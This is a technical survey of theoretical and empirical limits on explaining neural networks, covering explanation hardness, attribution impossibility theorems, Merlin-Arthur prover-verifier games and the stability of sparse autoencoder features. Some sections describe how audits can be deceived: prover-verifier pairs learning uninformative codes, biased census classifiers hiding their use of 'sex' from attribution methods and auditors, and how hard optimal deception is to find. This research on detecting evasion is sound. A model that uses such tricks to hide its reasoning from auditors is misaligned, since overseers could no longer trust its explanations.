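Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness result by relaxing two requirements. Their algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs. They also compare the size of its explanation with C, the average size, over all inputs, of the smallest set that always fixes the answer, rather than with the size of the smallest explanation for the same input.

Like the simplest anchors search, the algorithm adds one position at a time and needs only the model's outputs. It chooses the position that would most lower noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the output changes when we redraw each bit at random with some small probability p.

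With p = 0.1, each pixel flips with probability 0.05. The three-pixel classifier changes its answer when exactly one of pixels 1 and 2 flips, which has probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing pixel 1 or pixel 2 lowers this probability to 0.05, while fixing pixel 3 leaves it at 0.095. The algorithm therefore never picks pixel 3, although a search by precision scores all three pixels equally at the first step.

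Applying this procedure to every possible input would produce a decision tree, usually one far too large to build. But explaining one input requires only the path that input follows through the tree, and the explanation is the list of positions on that path. The algorithm then checks the explanation's precision by sampling and returns nothing if the precision is too low.

The weak point is the bound on the explanation's size. Let ε be the share of exceptions allowed and η the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. The proof shows that some tree of depth d, where d is about C²/(εη)⁹, is close enough to the classifier. The algorithm's tree may have to be as deep as (d/ε)³. If C is 2 and both ε and η are 0.1, the first depth is 4 × 10¹⁸ and the second is more than 10⁵⁸, leaving out constant factors. No image has that many pixels, so the bound allows an explanation that consists of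 the whole image. Wäldchen and colleagues come to the same conclusion for images of reasonable size. Actual explanations may be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features and inputs drawn uniformly at random. As *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) points out, it holds for most inputs but not all. This is a serious limitation for images, because a uniformly random image looks like television static, so a guarantee for most inputs could leave out every photograph.

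### What the proofs assume

The approximation result assumes P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Some lower bounds in computer science rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so bounds that relied on it are no longer supported.

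None of the theorems above relied on it. But people often say, as Wäldchen and colleagues do, that formal methods need exponential time to guarantee anything useful about a neural network. P ≠ NP is not enough to justify that claim, because it rules out polynomial time for these problems but allows running times between polynomial and exponential.

The results also depend on the units, because they are counts of positions. If we replace pixels 1 and 2 with their average and their difference, the smallest set that fixes the answer for the input 110 has one member instead of two.

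Using fewer units also makes an exhaustive search possible. An image divided into 16 patches has only 65,536 sets of patches. To be 95 percent sure of judging all of them correctly, with a margin of 0.1, we would need about 2,800 random completions for each set, or 185 million runs of the model. That is a lot for one explanation, but possible with a small network. The hardness theorem still holds, but it concerns how the amount of computation grows with the number of units.

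The result is then about patches, and it doesn't show which pixels in a patch matter. Similarly, if the units are concept scores from another network, we can prove that the score for "striped" determines the answer, but not that the stripes in the image do.

### What attribution scores can't show

Attribution methods such as SHAP avoid the search for a smallest set. The harder question is what anyone can conclude from their scores.

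Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions like whether a slightly higher credit score would improve someone's chance of getting a loan. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

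SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose a user looks at the scores and guesses whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases. If the user's rule is right at least 80 percent of the time for every model whose output rises, then it is right at most 20 percent of the time for some models whose output falls. The user could do as well by ignoring the scores and guessing "rises" 80 percent of the time.

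A model with one feature shows why. Let x be between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely in the baseline, and explain the output at x = 0.5. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x both output 0.5 at that point and have an average output of 0.5, so by completeness the feature's score is 0 in both, although one rises and the other falls. A constant model also gets 0. Changing a model only far from 0.5 can change its average, and therefore the feature's score, without changing its behavior near 0.5.

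The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks usually meet these conditions, but linear models don't, and the scores are reliable for them. Unlike the hardness results, this theorem doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, and more computing power wouldn't help because the scores don't contain the information.

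Explanation methods could still do better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to test this. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to random guessing.

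They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. For example, we might ask whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms. For one pixel, their formula requires only five runs, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

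### Giving credit to groups

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to questions about groups of features, so grouping doesn't make these scores reliable. But it does help with the separate problem that scores for single features often can't add up correctly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies models whose output is a sum of contributions from parts of the input. It sets hidden parts to 0 and compares the contributions with the true effect of revealing each possible set of parts.

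In the three-pixel example, 0 means white. For the image 110, revealing only pixel 1 changes an all-white image to 100, and the answer falls from 1 to 0. Revealing only pixel 2 has the same effect, but revealing both leaves the answer at 1. If each of these pixels contributes −1, the sum is right for either pixel alone but predicts a change of −2 for both, when the true change is 0. The errors over the eight sets of revealed pixels then add up to 4, and no other values for the pixels give a smaller total. Adding a contribution of 2 for the pair {1, 2} removes every error.

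This works because the classifier is the polynomial 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂, which has three terms besides the constant. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. The number depends on how we encode the input. If black is 1 and white is −1, the same classifier is ½ + ½x₁x₂, and one group is enough.

They also prove a lower bound on the error of single-feature models for polynomials with two overlapping terms. They calculated this bound for up to 20 features and, from a fitted curve, conjecture that it grows exponentially. This growth is less alarming than it sounds because the error is a total over 2^d sets. By their curve, the average error per set with 18 features is only about 0.0005, since the true effect is zero for almost all sets. A related test starts from the full input and hides parts of it, with a target that is 1 only when every part is present. The average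 error in that test is about 0.18 with 20 features, which is a more serious failure.

Their method turns an existing classifier into a sum over groups. One added network selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20 percent of the image's patches. The original classifier scores each group separately, and a second added network sets each score's weight. Five groups worked about as well as 20.

On ImageNet photographs, the new model had an error rate of 26.7 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for the best earlier self-attributing design tested and 9.7 percent for the original classifier. The sum describes the new model exactly, but each score in it comes from a network that nobody has explained. The choice of patches alone could have revealed the answer, so the researchers trained a classifier on only the outlines of the groups. It did no better than chance.

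### Proofs about trained networks

La Malfa and colleagues used verifiers to prove such claims about trained networks. Their shortest robust explanations are prime implicants of the statement "if the words stay within their ranges, the answer stays the same". Without those ranges, the researchers expect the explanation would usually be the entire text.

Each candidate explanation needs its own proof from a verifier, so the number of candidates largely determines how much computation is needed. With wide ranges, the search was often hard to complete. La Malfa et al. sped it up by generating batches of counterexamples that each changed only a few words, because a counterexample rules out more candidates when it changes fewer words. You et al. mention that Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train a model from the start to base its predictions on small sufficient sets.

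Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Suppose the adding network received 100 pixels, 98 of them with no connection to the hidden layer. Checking by brute force that it answers 1 exactly when pixels 1 and 2 are equal would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. But we can see from the weights that the hidden layer depends only on x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1 or 2, so three calculations are enough. The proof is short because it uses a feature of the computation, the number of black pixels among the first two.

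We can also prove that part of a network is enough for some inputs. If pixel 1 is black, 1 − x₁ − x₂ is never above zero, so h₂ is 0 however bright pixel 2 is. Then h₁ alone gives the network's output. This proof covers infinitely many gray values of pixel 2, which no finite number of test runs could do.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. A major obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure added up. Checking each error separately would make the proof long, so a short proof has to allow for the worst case.

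## What can be proved by a game between provers and a verifier

No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a small feature that determines a network's output. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid this problem by training first and measuring success afterwards, just as researchers usually test a network's accuracy rather than prove in advance that it will classify well. Under certain assumptions, two error rates of their Merlin-Arthur classifier on test data give a lower bound on the precision of its features. The method doesn't need a model of what the hidden parts of an input might contain.

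The name comes from interactive proof systems, in which a verifier checks evidence from a prover it can't trust. Here the prover, Merlin, is a program that receives the whole input and selects one feature, such as a few pixels. The verifier, Arthur, is a neural network that receives only this feature and has to predict the input's class.

### Why one prover is not enough

Suppose Arthur has to distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would learn this code and always give the right class, although neither patch is evidence for it. Wäldchen and colleagues call this cheating. It can happen unintentionally, because training rewards any code that produces correct answers. When they trained only Merlin and Arthur on five kinds of handwritten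 digit, the error rate stayed low even when the features carried little information about the digit.

The same trick works on the three-pixel images if Merlin may show only one pixel. Merlin shows pixel 1 when the answer is 1 and pixel 2 when the answer is 0. Arthur can then ignore the colors and answer based on which pixel is visible. This makes Arthur right about all eight images, although every feature it receives has a precision of 1/2.

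A second prover, Morgana, prevents this by selecting features that lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur's input doesn't identify which prover sent the feature, and Arthur may answer "Don't know". Against the one-pixel code, Morgana shows pixel 2 of the image 110, and Arthur answers 0. This attack works on every image, so training with Morgana removes the code. If the provers may show two pixels, Merlin can show pixels 1 and 2, whose values always determine the class. Arthur can answer "Don't know" to anything else, so Morgana can't cause a wrong answer.

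Arthur has to judge each feature separately. In a rival design called debate, the verifier sees both provers' features before it decides. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which the verifier is then always right, even though almost none of the features is informative by itself. Each input is a pair of neighboring numbers. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on form one class, and (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on form the other. Apart from the ends of the list, each number occurs once in each class, so by itself it is no evidence for either. Merlin always sends the smaller number. If Morgana sends the larger one, Arthur knows the whole pair. If Morgana sends the same number or nothing, Arthur correctly assumes that the number it has is the smaller one.

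### The bound on precision

The theorem is about Merlin's average precision, Pr(M). Take a random input, let Merlin choose a feature from it, and find the probability that another input with this feature has the same true class. Pr(M) is the average of that probability over all inputs. For two classes, it depends on five quantities:

- ε_c, the completeness error, is the share of inputs for which Arthur doesn't give the correct class when it sees Merlin's feature.
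- ε_s, the soundness error, is the share of inputs for which Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class. "Don't know" counts as an error for completeness but not for soundness. Both errors are for whichever class has the higher rate.
- B, the class imbalance, is the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
- α, the relative success rate, compares the provers. It is how often Morgana convinces Arthur of a class when the input belongs to the other class, divided by how often Merlin does so when the class is correct. It counts only inputs that contain a feature Merlin successfully uses for that class, and takes the lower of the two classes' values.
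- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, or AFC.

The bound is

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

The proof starts with the set F of all features that Merlin successfully uses for one class. Because the completeness error is low, nearly every input in that class has some feature from F. If Morgana finds such features whenever they exist, a low soundness error means that few inputs in the other class have one. Having some feature from F is therefore good evidence for the class. But an explanation shows a single feature, which could be much weaker evidence than the set as a whole. The AFC limits how much weaker it can be.

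To calculate the AFC, we first choose a set of features F and one of the two classes, and keep only the inputs that have at least one feature from F. For each feature z in F, we divide the share of the remaining inputs in the other class that have z by the share in the chosen class that have z. We then assign each remaining input in the chosen class the largest ratio among its features from F, and average these ratios. The AFC is the highest such average over all choices of F and class. It is large when the features in a set occur together in a few inputs of one class but are spread across many inputs of the other, with few in each.

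### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 made-up pictures, seven in each class. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one that shows six kinds of fruit. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one that shows all six fish.

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever the picture contains one, and Arthur accepts these as evidence. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur, so both error rates are 1/7. But each individual fish or fruit appears in one picture of each class, so the true precision is 1/2 and no single feature gives any information about the class.

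Of the first-class pictures that contain fish, one in six has a given fish. In the second class, only one picture contains fish, and it has all of them. The ratio is 1 divided by 1/6, so the AFC is 6. With B and α equal to 1, the bound is

1 − 1/7 − (6/7)/(6/7 + 6/7) = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36.

This is correct, since the true value is 0.5. If we left out the AFC by setting κ to 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 5/7 on the precision, which is too high. With n kinds of fish and fruit, the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), so it approaches the true value as n grows. With 99 kinds, both error rates would be only 1 percent, but the features would still be worthless.

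The three-pixel images have a mild version of the same problem. "Pixel 1 is black" and "pixel 2 is white" each have a precision of 1/2. Together they cover all four images that get the answer 1, and each of those images has exactly one of the two features. They cover only two of the other four images, and those two have both features. The ratio for this set is 2.

A classifier with much lower error rates than the fish and fruit classifier can also lose its guarantee. The table assumes a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.01, and B and α equal to 1. The last column shows the precision converted to mutual information, which is at most 1 bit.

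| AFC | Precision is at least | Information about the class is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

Once the AFC exceeds about 78, the bound is below 1/2 and no longer rules out uninformative features. Some explanations can also be weak even when the average precision is high. An average precision of 0.94 guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 for about 70 percent of inputs, and an average of 0.85 guarantees it for only 25 percent.

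### When Morgana is too weak

The bound depends on κ and α only through their ratio κ/α, so a weak Morgana loosens it just as a high AFC does. If Morgana succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin, the first row of the table becomes the second.

Morgana can also be weak because its task is harder than Merlin's. In another constructed example, each image in one class has k nonzero pixels whose values sum to a fixed number s. Each of these images has a partner in the other class that contains the same k values among many others. For the first class, Merlin shows all k nonzero pixels, and Arthur checks that they sum to s. For the second, Merlin shows any k + 1 nonzero pixels, which no image in the first class has. Arthur is always right, but the k pixels occur in both classes. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find k pixels that sum to s in an image with many nonzero pixels, which is NP-hard.

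Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare and recommend giving Morgana at least as much computing power as Merlin. For small tables, Morgana can try every choice of columns. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns from 14.

With a perfect Morgana, they also prove a guarantee that doesn't involve the AFC. If Merlin's choice of features allows Arthur to fail on only a small share of inputs, removing those inputs leaves a dataset on which the features completely determine the class. In the fish example, this dataset consists of the 12 pictures with a single fish or fruit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the original set of 14.

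### The choice of features

Nobody knows how to calculate the AFC of a complex dataset, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it is at most the number of features in any one input. The choice of feature space therefore changes what the theorem can guarantee.

For patches of a fixed size, the number of features is roughly the number of pixels, d. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 676 patches of 3 × 3 pixels. With the error rates from the table and an AFC of 676, the bound falls to 0.07. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 with the same completeness error would require a soundness error below about 1 in 13,500. An auditor would have to test about 40,000 images without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the soundness error is that low.

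If any subset of pixels counts as a feature, an image of d pixels has 2^d features, and the limit on the AFC becomes useless. Some datasets do have an enormous AFC, so the weakness isn't only in the proof. For example, suppose images have four pixels, one class contains the six images with exactly two red pixels, and the other contains only the all-red image. If the features are pairs of red pixels, each image in the first class has one and the all-red image has all six, so the AFC is 6. For d pixels and features of m pixels each, the same construction gives an AFC of "d choose m", the number of ways to choose m pixels from d.

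The calculation is the same for concepts. If Merlin selects m of C concepts, an input has "C choose m" features. Replacing pixels with concepts doesn't by itself lower the limit, and can raise it. Choosing 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a small photograph allows about 5 × 10⁶⁰ features, while choosing 32 concepts from a list of 10,000 allows more than 10⁹².

Turan and colleagues, who moved the game to concepts, give a much lower limit on the AFC in an appendix, the number of active concepts in an input. They define Merlin's feature as the whole set of selected concepts with their values, but the limit would hold if Merlin sent one concept at a time. Under their definition, the four-pixel example contradicts the limit if we read each red pixel as an active concept. No image has more than four active concepts and Merlin selects two, but the AFC is 6.

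### Hiding discrimination from an auditor

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game prevents a known kind of manipulation, in which someone trains a biased model to produce explanations that look innocent. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men. Merlin could send Arthur one column of each record, and they penalized Merlin for sending the column "sex".

Without Morgana, the penalty let a dishonest employer hide the bias. Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, and Arthur still discriminated. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90 percent, the classifier could no longer both act on the bias and hide it. Merlin sent "sex" again despite the penalty. When they nearly tripled the penalty, Merlin stopped sending "sex", but Arthur then classified only 45 percent of the records correctly.

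For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task and tried to hide the networks' use of the "sex" column from six standard attribution methods, training a new network for each method. These networks were over 98 percent accurate, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the column. Networks that didn't receive the column were at most 75 percent accurate, so the others must have used it.

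The researchers had removed two columns, marital status and relationship, because they correlate strongly with sex. When they included those columns, Merlin avoided "sex" under the higher penalty and mostly sent "relationship", and Arthur was right 71 percent of the time. The theorem allows this because "relationship" (with values such as "husband") is informative about sex, but someone still has to decide whether an employer may use it.

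An auditor could apply the method by training a separate Morgana against a company's Arthur. If the auditor's Morgana is weaker than the company's Merlin, however, the auditor will overestimate the soundness. Accidental correlations in the data, like the one between ships and water, can also mislead everyone involved. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a selected feature must either be informative in the real world or relate to the class differently in the test data than in the real world, so an odd explanation can at least point to a flaw in the dataset.

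### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues measured precision directly and compared it with the bound, which is possible on simple images. They used pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and looked for other images in the dataset with exactly the same values at the selected pixels. One feature from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all 2s.

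They calculated the bound assuming that the AFC and the relative success rate don't weaken it much. The bound was always below the measured precision, and close to it when Merlin could show many pixels. With very few pixels it was much too low, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, which raises the completeness error for that class. It was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched each test image separately, which gave Morgana an advantage.

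These results are consistent with a low AFC, but they don't measure it. A dataset with a high AFC could pass the same test if Merlin happened not to exploit it. The test also works only where features recur in other images, so it can't be used on most photographs.

### How hard it is to exploit the loophole

A high AFC does harm only if Merlin and Arthur find the set of features that produces it. Wäldchen and colleagues see two obstacles. The set has to work as a code on test data as well as training data, and finding it may take too much computation.

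Wäldchen studied the second obstacle using the graph of inputs and certificates described earlier. A dishonest Merlin and Arthur want the least informative certificates that still keep both error rates within given limits. Wäldchen proved that finding these certificates is NP-hard, by showing that a method for finding them could also solve a known problem called densest k-subgraph. That problem is to choose k points in a network with as many lines between them as possible.

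The proof turns each point into an input outside the class, and each line into two inputs inside the class and two certificates. The first certificate belongs only to the two inputs inside the class, so its precision is 1. The second also belongs to the inputs for the two ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2. Merlin wants to use as many of the second kind as possible, but each one exposes two outside inputs to Morgana, and the soundness limit allows at most k exposed inputs. Merlin therefore deceives best by using the second certificates of the lines within the densest group of k points.

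Approximating the best deception is also hard if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture is true. The conjecture is, roughly, that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one with an unusually dense group of points hidden in it. It implies that no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of certificates.

This factor grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is 10 with 100 million certificates. In a dataset where the best deception would bring precision down to 0.5, the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that always brings it down to 0.95. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so deception may be easy on particular datasets. Wäldchen stresses that the result doesn't yet rule out deception. Nobody has proved that deception is hard on typical data, which would be more reassuring.

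The Dense-vs-Random conjecture seems to have survived the refutations of 2026. In October, *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, 2026) still used it as evidence that a better algorithm for another problem is unlikely. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) lists five well-known hypotheses that were refuted with the help of AI, and adds a sixth. Dense-vs-Random isn't among them, but this is weak evidence because the list covers a different part of complexity theory.

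A separate hardness result for densest k-subgraph relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. According to the references in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), its author, Pasin Manurangsi, posted a new version on October 27 that assumes "Almost-ETH" instead. Wäldchen's proof doesn't use that result, and the NP-hardness of finding the best deception needs only P ≠ NP.

### From pixels to concepts

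Turan and colleagues' Neural Concept Verifier uses concepts in the same game. For photographs, CLIP first scores how well each of 10,000 common words and short phrases matches the image. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur gives a class or abstains. Training adjusts the three players but leaves CLIP unchanged. For computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the researchers replaced CLIP with a concept extractor that had learned from similar scenes without labels.

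In the table, accuracy is how often Arthur picks the right class when given Merlin's features. Soundness is how often Arthur avoids picking a wrong class when given Morgana's. The last column shows the accuracy of the concept-based Arthur before the game, when it could use every concept score.

| Dataset | Concepts: accuracy | Concepts: soundness | Pixels: accuracy | Pixels: soundness | All concepts, no game |
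|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 83.3% | 99.99% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 67.0% | 99.9% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 77.1% |
| Generated scenes, 3 classes | 98.9% | 100% | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.1% |
| Generated scenes, 7 classes | 97.9% | 100% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 97.8% |

On photographs, the concept version is far more accurate than the pixel version. It also trains faster on CIFAR-100, taking about 20 minutes once CLIP has calculated the scores, compared with 1.3 days for the pixel version.

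But this isn't a fair test of concepts against pixels. The concept version starts with CLIP, while the pixel version starts with ResNet-18, a much smaller network. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels, each a single color, whereas CLIP calculates each concept score from the whole image. An ordinary network that saw all the pixels reached 81 percent, so the pixel version's 15 percent is mostly due to how little of the image Arthur received. On the generated scenes, where it could show 1,500 of 16,384 pixels, the pixel version was nearly as accurate as the concept version. A fairer comparison would give both versions CLIP and let the pixel version show larger patches.

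The game lowered the concept version's accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the concept version was also slightly less accurate than an ordinary concept bottleneck model, which reached 69 percent.

The game adds soundness. When Turan and colleagues trained Arthur without Morgana's objective, accuracy stayed high but soundness fell to 38 percent on CIFAR-100 and 10 percent on ImageNet. With Morgana's objective, soundness was close to 100 percent. An Arthur that always abstained would also score 100 percent on soundness, but this Arthur was usually right as well. The test used one trained Morgana with the same design as Merlin, and a stronger attacker might do better.

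The game also made models rely less on shortcuts. In one version of the generated scenes, irrelevant properties, such as the color gray, were correlated with certain classes in training but not in the test. When 5 percent of the training images were free of shortcuts, the concept version scored 98.9 percent on the three-class test, compared with 96.1 percent for a similar concept model trained without the game. When all the training images had shortcuts, the game didn't help on that test (94.2 percent with the game, 95.0 percent without).

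### What the concept version guarantees

Calculating the theorem's bound requires values for the AFC and the relative success rate, and Turan and colleagues concede that these cannot in general be estimated from data. They don't calculate it for any of their experiments, and treat the theory as motivation for measuring completeness and soundness.

Even with ideal constants, the bound would guarantee nothing for a typical ImageNet class. The theorem covers only two classes, so each ImageNet class is treated as one class and all the others as the second. Arthur recognizes the average class 67 percent of the time, so the completeness error is about 0.33 and the bound can't guarantee a precision above 0.67. But only one image in 1,000 belongs to a given class, so two random images agree on whether they belong to it 99.8 percent of the time. A feature with no information would therefore have a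 precision of 0.998, which is already higher than 0.67.

Precision is also hard to measure here. Two photographs share a feature only if they have exactly the same scores for all 32 selected concepts, which almost never happens because CLIP's scores are continuous. Nearly every feature would therefore have a precision of 1 in a finite collection, as with large patches of a photograph. Arthur also receives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and the scores may leak information that the concepts' names don't convey, as in other concept models.

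The names are often sensible. For photographs of cowboy hats, Merlin most often selected "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, it most often selected "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The first two restate the answer, because class names were deliberately left in the vocabulary, and it is unclear what "yen" has to do with candles. Soundness doesn't establish that a name fits, because Arthur can learn to use any score that reliably goes with a class.

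## Whether a model has one correct set of features

A proof about a feature applies only to the feature someone chose. If two lists of features describe a model equally well, a search of one list for signs of danger may miss a feature that appears only on the other. Some researchers hope that better tools will converge on a single correct list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its features breaks down into simpler ones).

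### When only one dictionary fits

The activations alone can determine the right dictionary of directions under three conditions:

- Sparsity: each activation uses at most k directions.
- Incoherence: no two different combinations of k directions give the same activation, or nearly the same one.
- Varied data: the features occur in many combinations and at many strengths.

The pentagon of five directions in two dimensions fails the incoherence condition for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 together can look exactly like feature 2. Even someone who knew all five directions couldn't tell which features were present.

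Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong form of uniqueness for a dictionary of M directions that meets the conditions and describes every activation exactly, using at most K directions at a time. No other incoherent dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than K directions at a time, or with the same M and K. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some inputs. In the adding network's hidden layer, M is 2 and K is 1, and the only dictionary that fits consists of "both black" and "both white".

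This theorem is about the shortest exact description of the activations, which may leave out directions that the rest of the model uses. In the earlier example of a thousand animals with fifty attributes, one direction per animal gives the shortest descriptions. If the activations came only from those animals, the features under this theorem would be the animal directions, even if later parts of the model also used the direction for "size".

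*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sparse data can determine the smallest set of features even when their number is unknown, but the proof requires at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder's only optimal solution recovers all the true features when almost every activation contains just one feature. When more features are active, some can shrink or vanish. TopK autoencoders usually keep dozens of features active, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

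Real autoencoders also reconstruct activations only approximately. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate and still activate different features for the same input. They also prove that two autoencoders will nearly agree if both have low error on almost every input, their features occur in varied combinations, and the directions active on any two inputs are distinct enough. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does.

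Nelson and colleagues tested this on made-up data with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions. Matched directions from two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder had an average cosine of only 0.61, an angle of more than 45 degrees. An improved version, which allowed negative strengths and refined its estimates in several steps, reached 0.999. But on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average cosine was 0.80 for the improved version and 0.81 for the standard one, even though the improved version had lower reconstruction error. They attribute this to the training process. Another possible cause is that the model's activations aren't sparse sums of this kind.

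### The same data with different seeds

A "seed" determines the random numbers from which an autoencoder starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair the features of the two dictionaries in the way that maximizes their average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine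 autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Someone who trained only one autoencoder could therefore miss meaningful features. Agreement between autoencoders rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders that penalize total activation strength also agreed more than TopK ones.

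Training on more data also makes autoencoders' features more consistent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on only some of the activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For the language model Gemma 2, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 percent with 5 million activations to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has settled on particular features. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, autoencoders trained on less data will agree with the reference if there is one best set of features and training finds it. Because the theorem assumes that such a set exists, it can't settle whether one does.

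Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75 percent, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. They also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

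The unstable features covered similar parts of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another. The runs may have produced different directions for the same subspace. In a plane, for example, one run might produce directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent every point in the plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other.

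The same thing happened with made-up data whose true features lay in a subspace with few dimensions. The autoencoders found the subspace, but not the individual features. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that a model has no true features. But in GPT-2, the unstable directions effectively spanned about 60 percent of the dimensions. Any two subspaces that large must overlap, which weakens the evidence for a shared subspace.

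### Split, merged and absorbed features

Dictionaries of different sizes can also contain different features. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. Adding a feature unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Adding a feature that closely resembled an existing one usually made the reconstructions worse, because both features now contributed the same information.

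A feature in the smaller dictionary often split into several narrower ones in the larger dictionary. But some features in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To study such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

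They conclude that larger dictionaries add missing features but also merge simpler ones, so making a dictionary larger is unlikely to produce a canonical list. Their evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that "Einstein" isn't a basic feature. Einstein, like the elephant, could be a sum of attributes and still have a direction that some part of the model reads separately.

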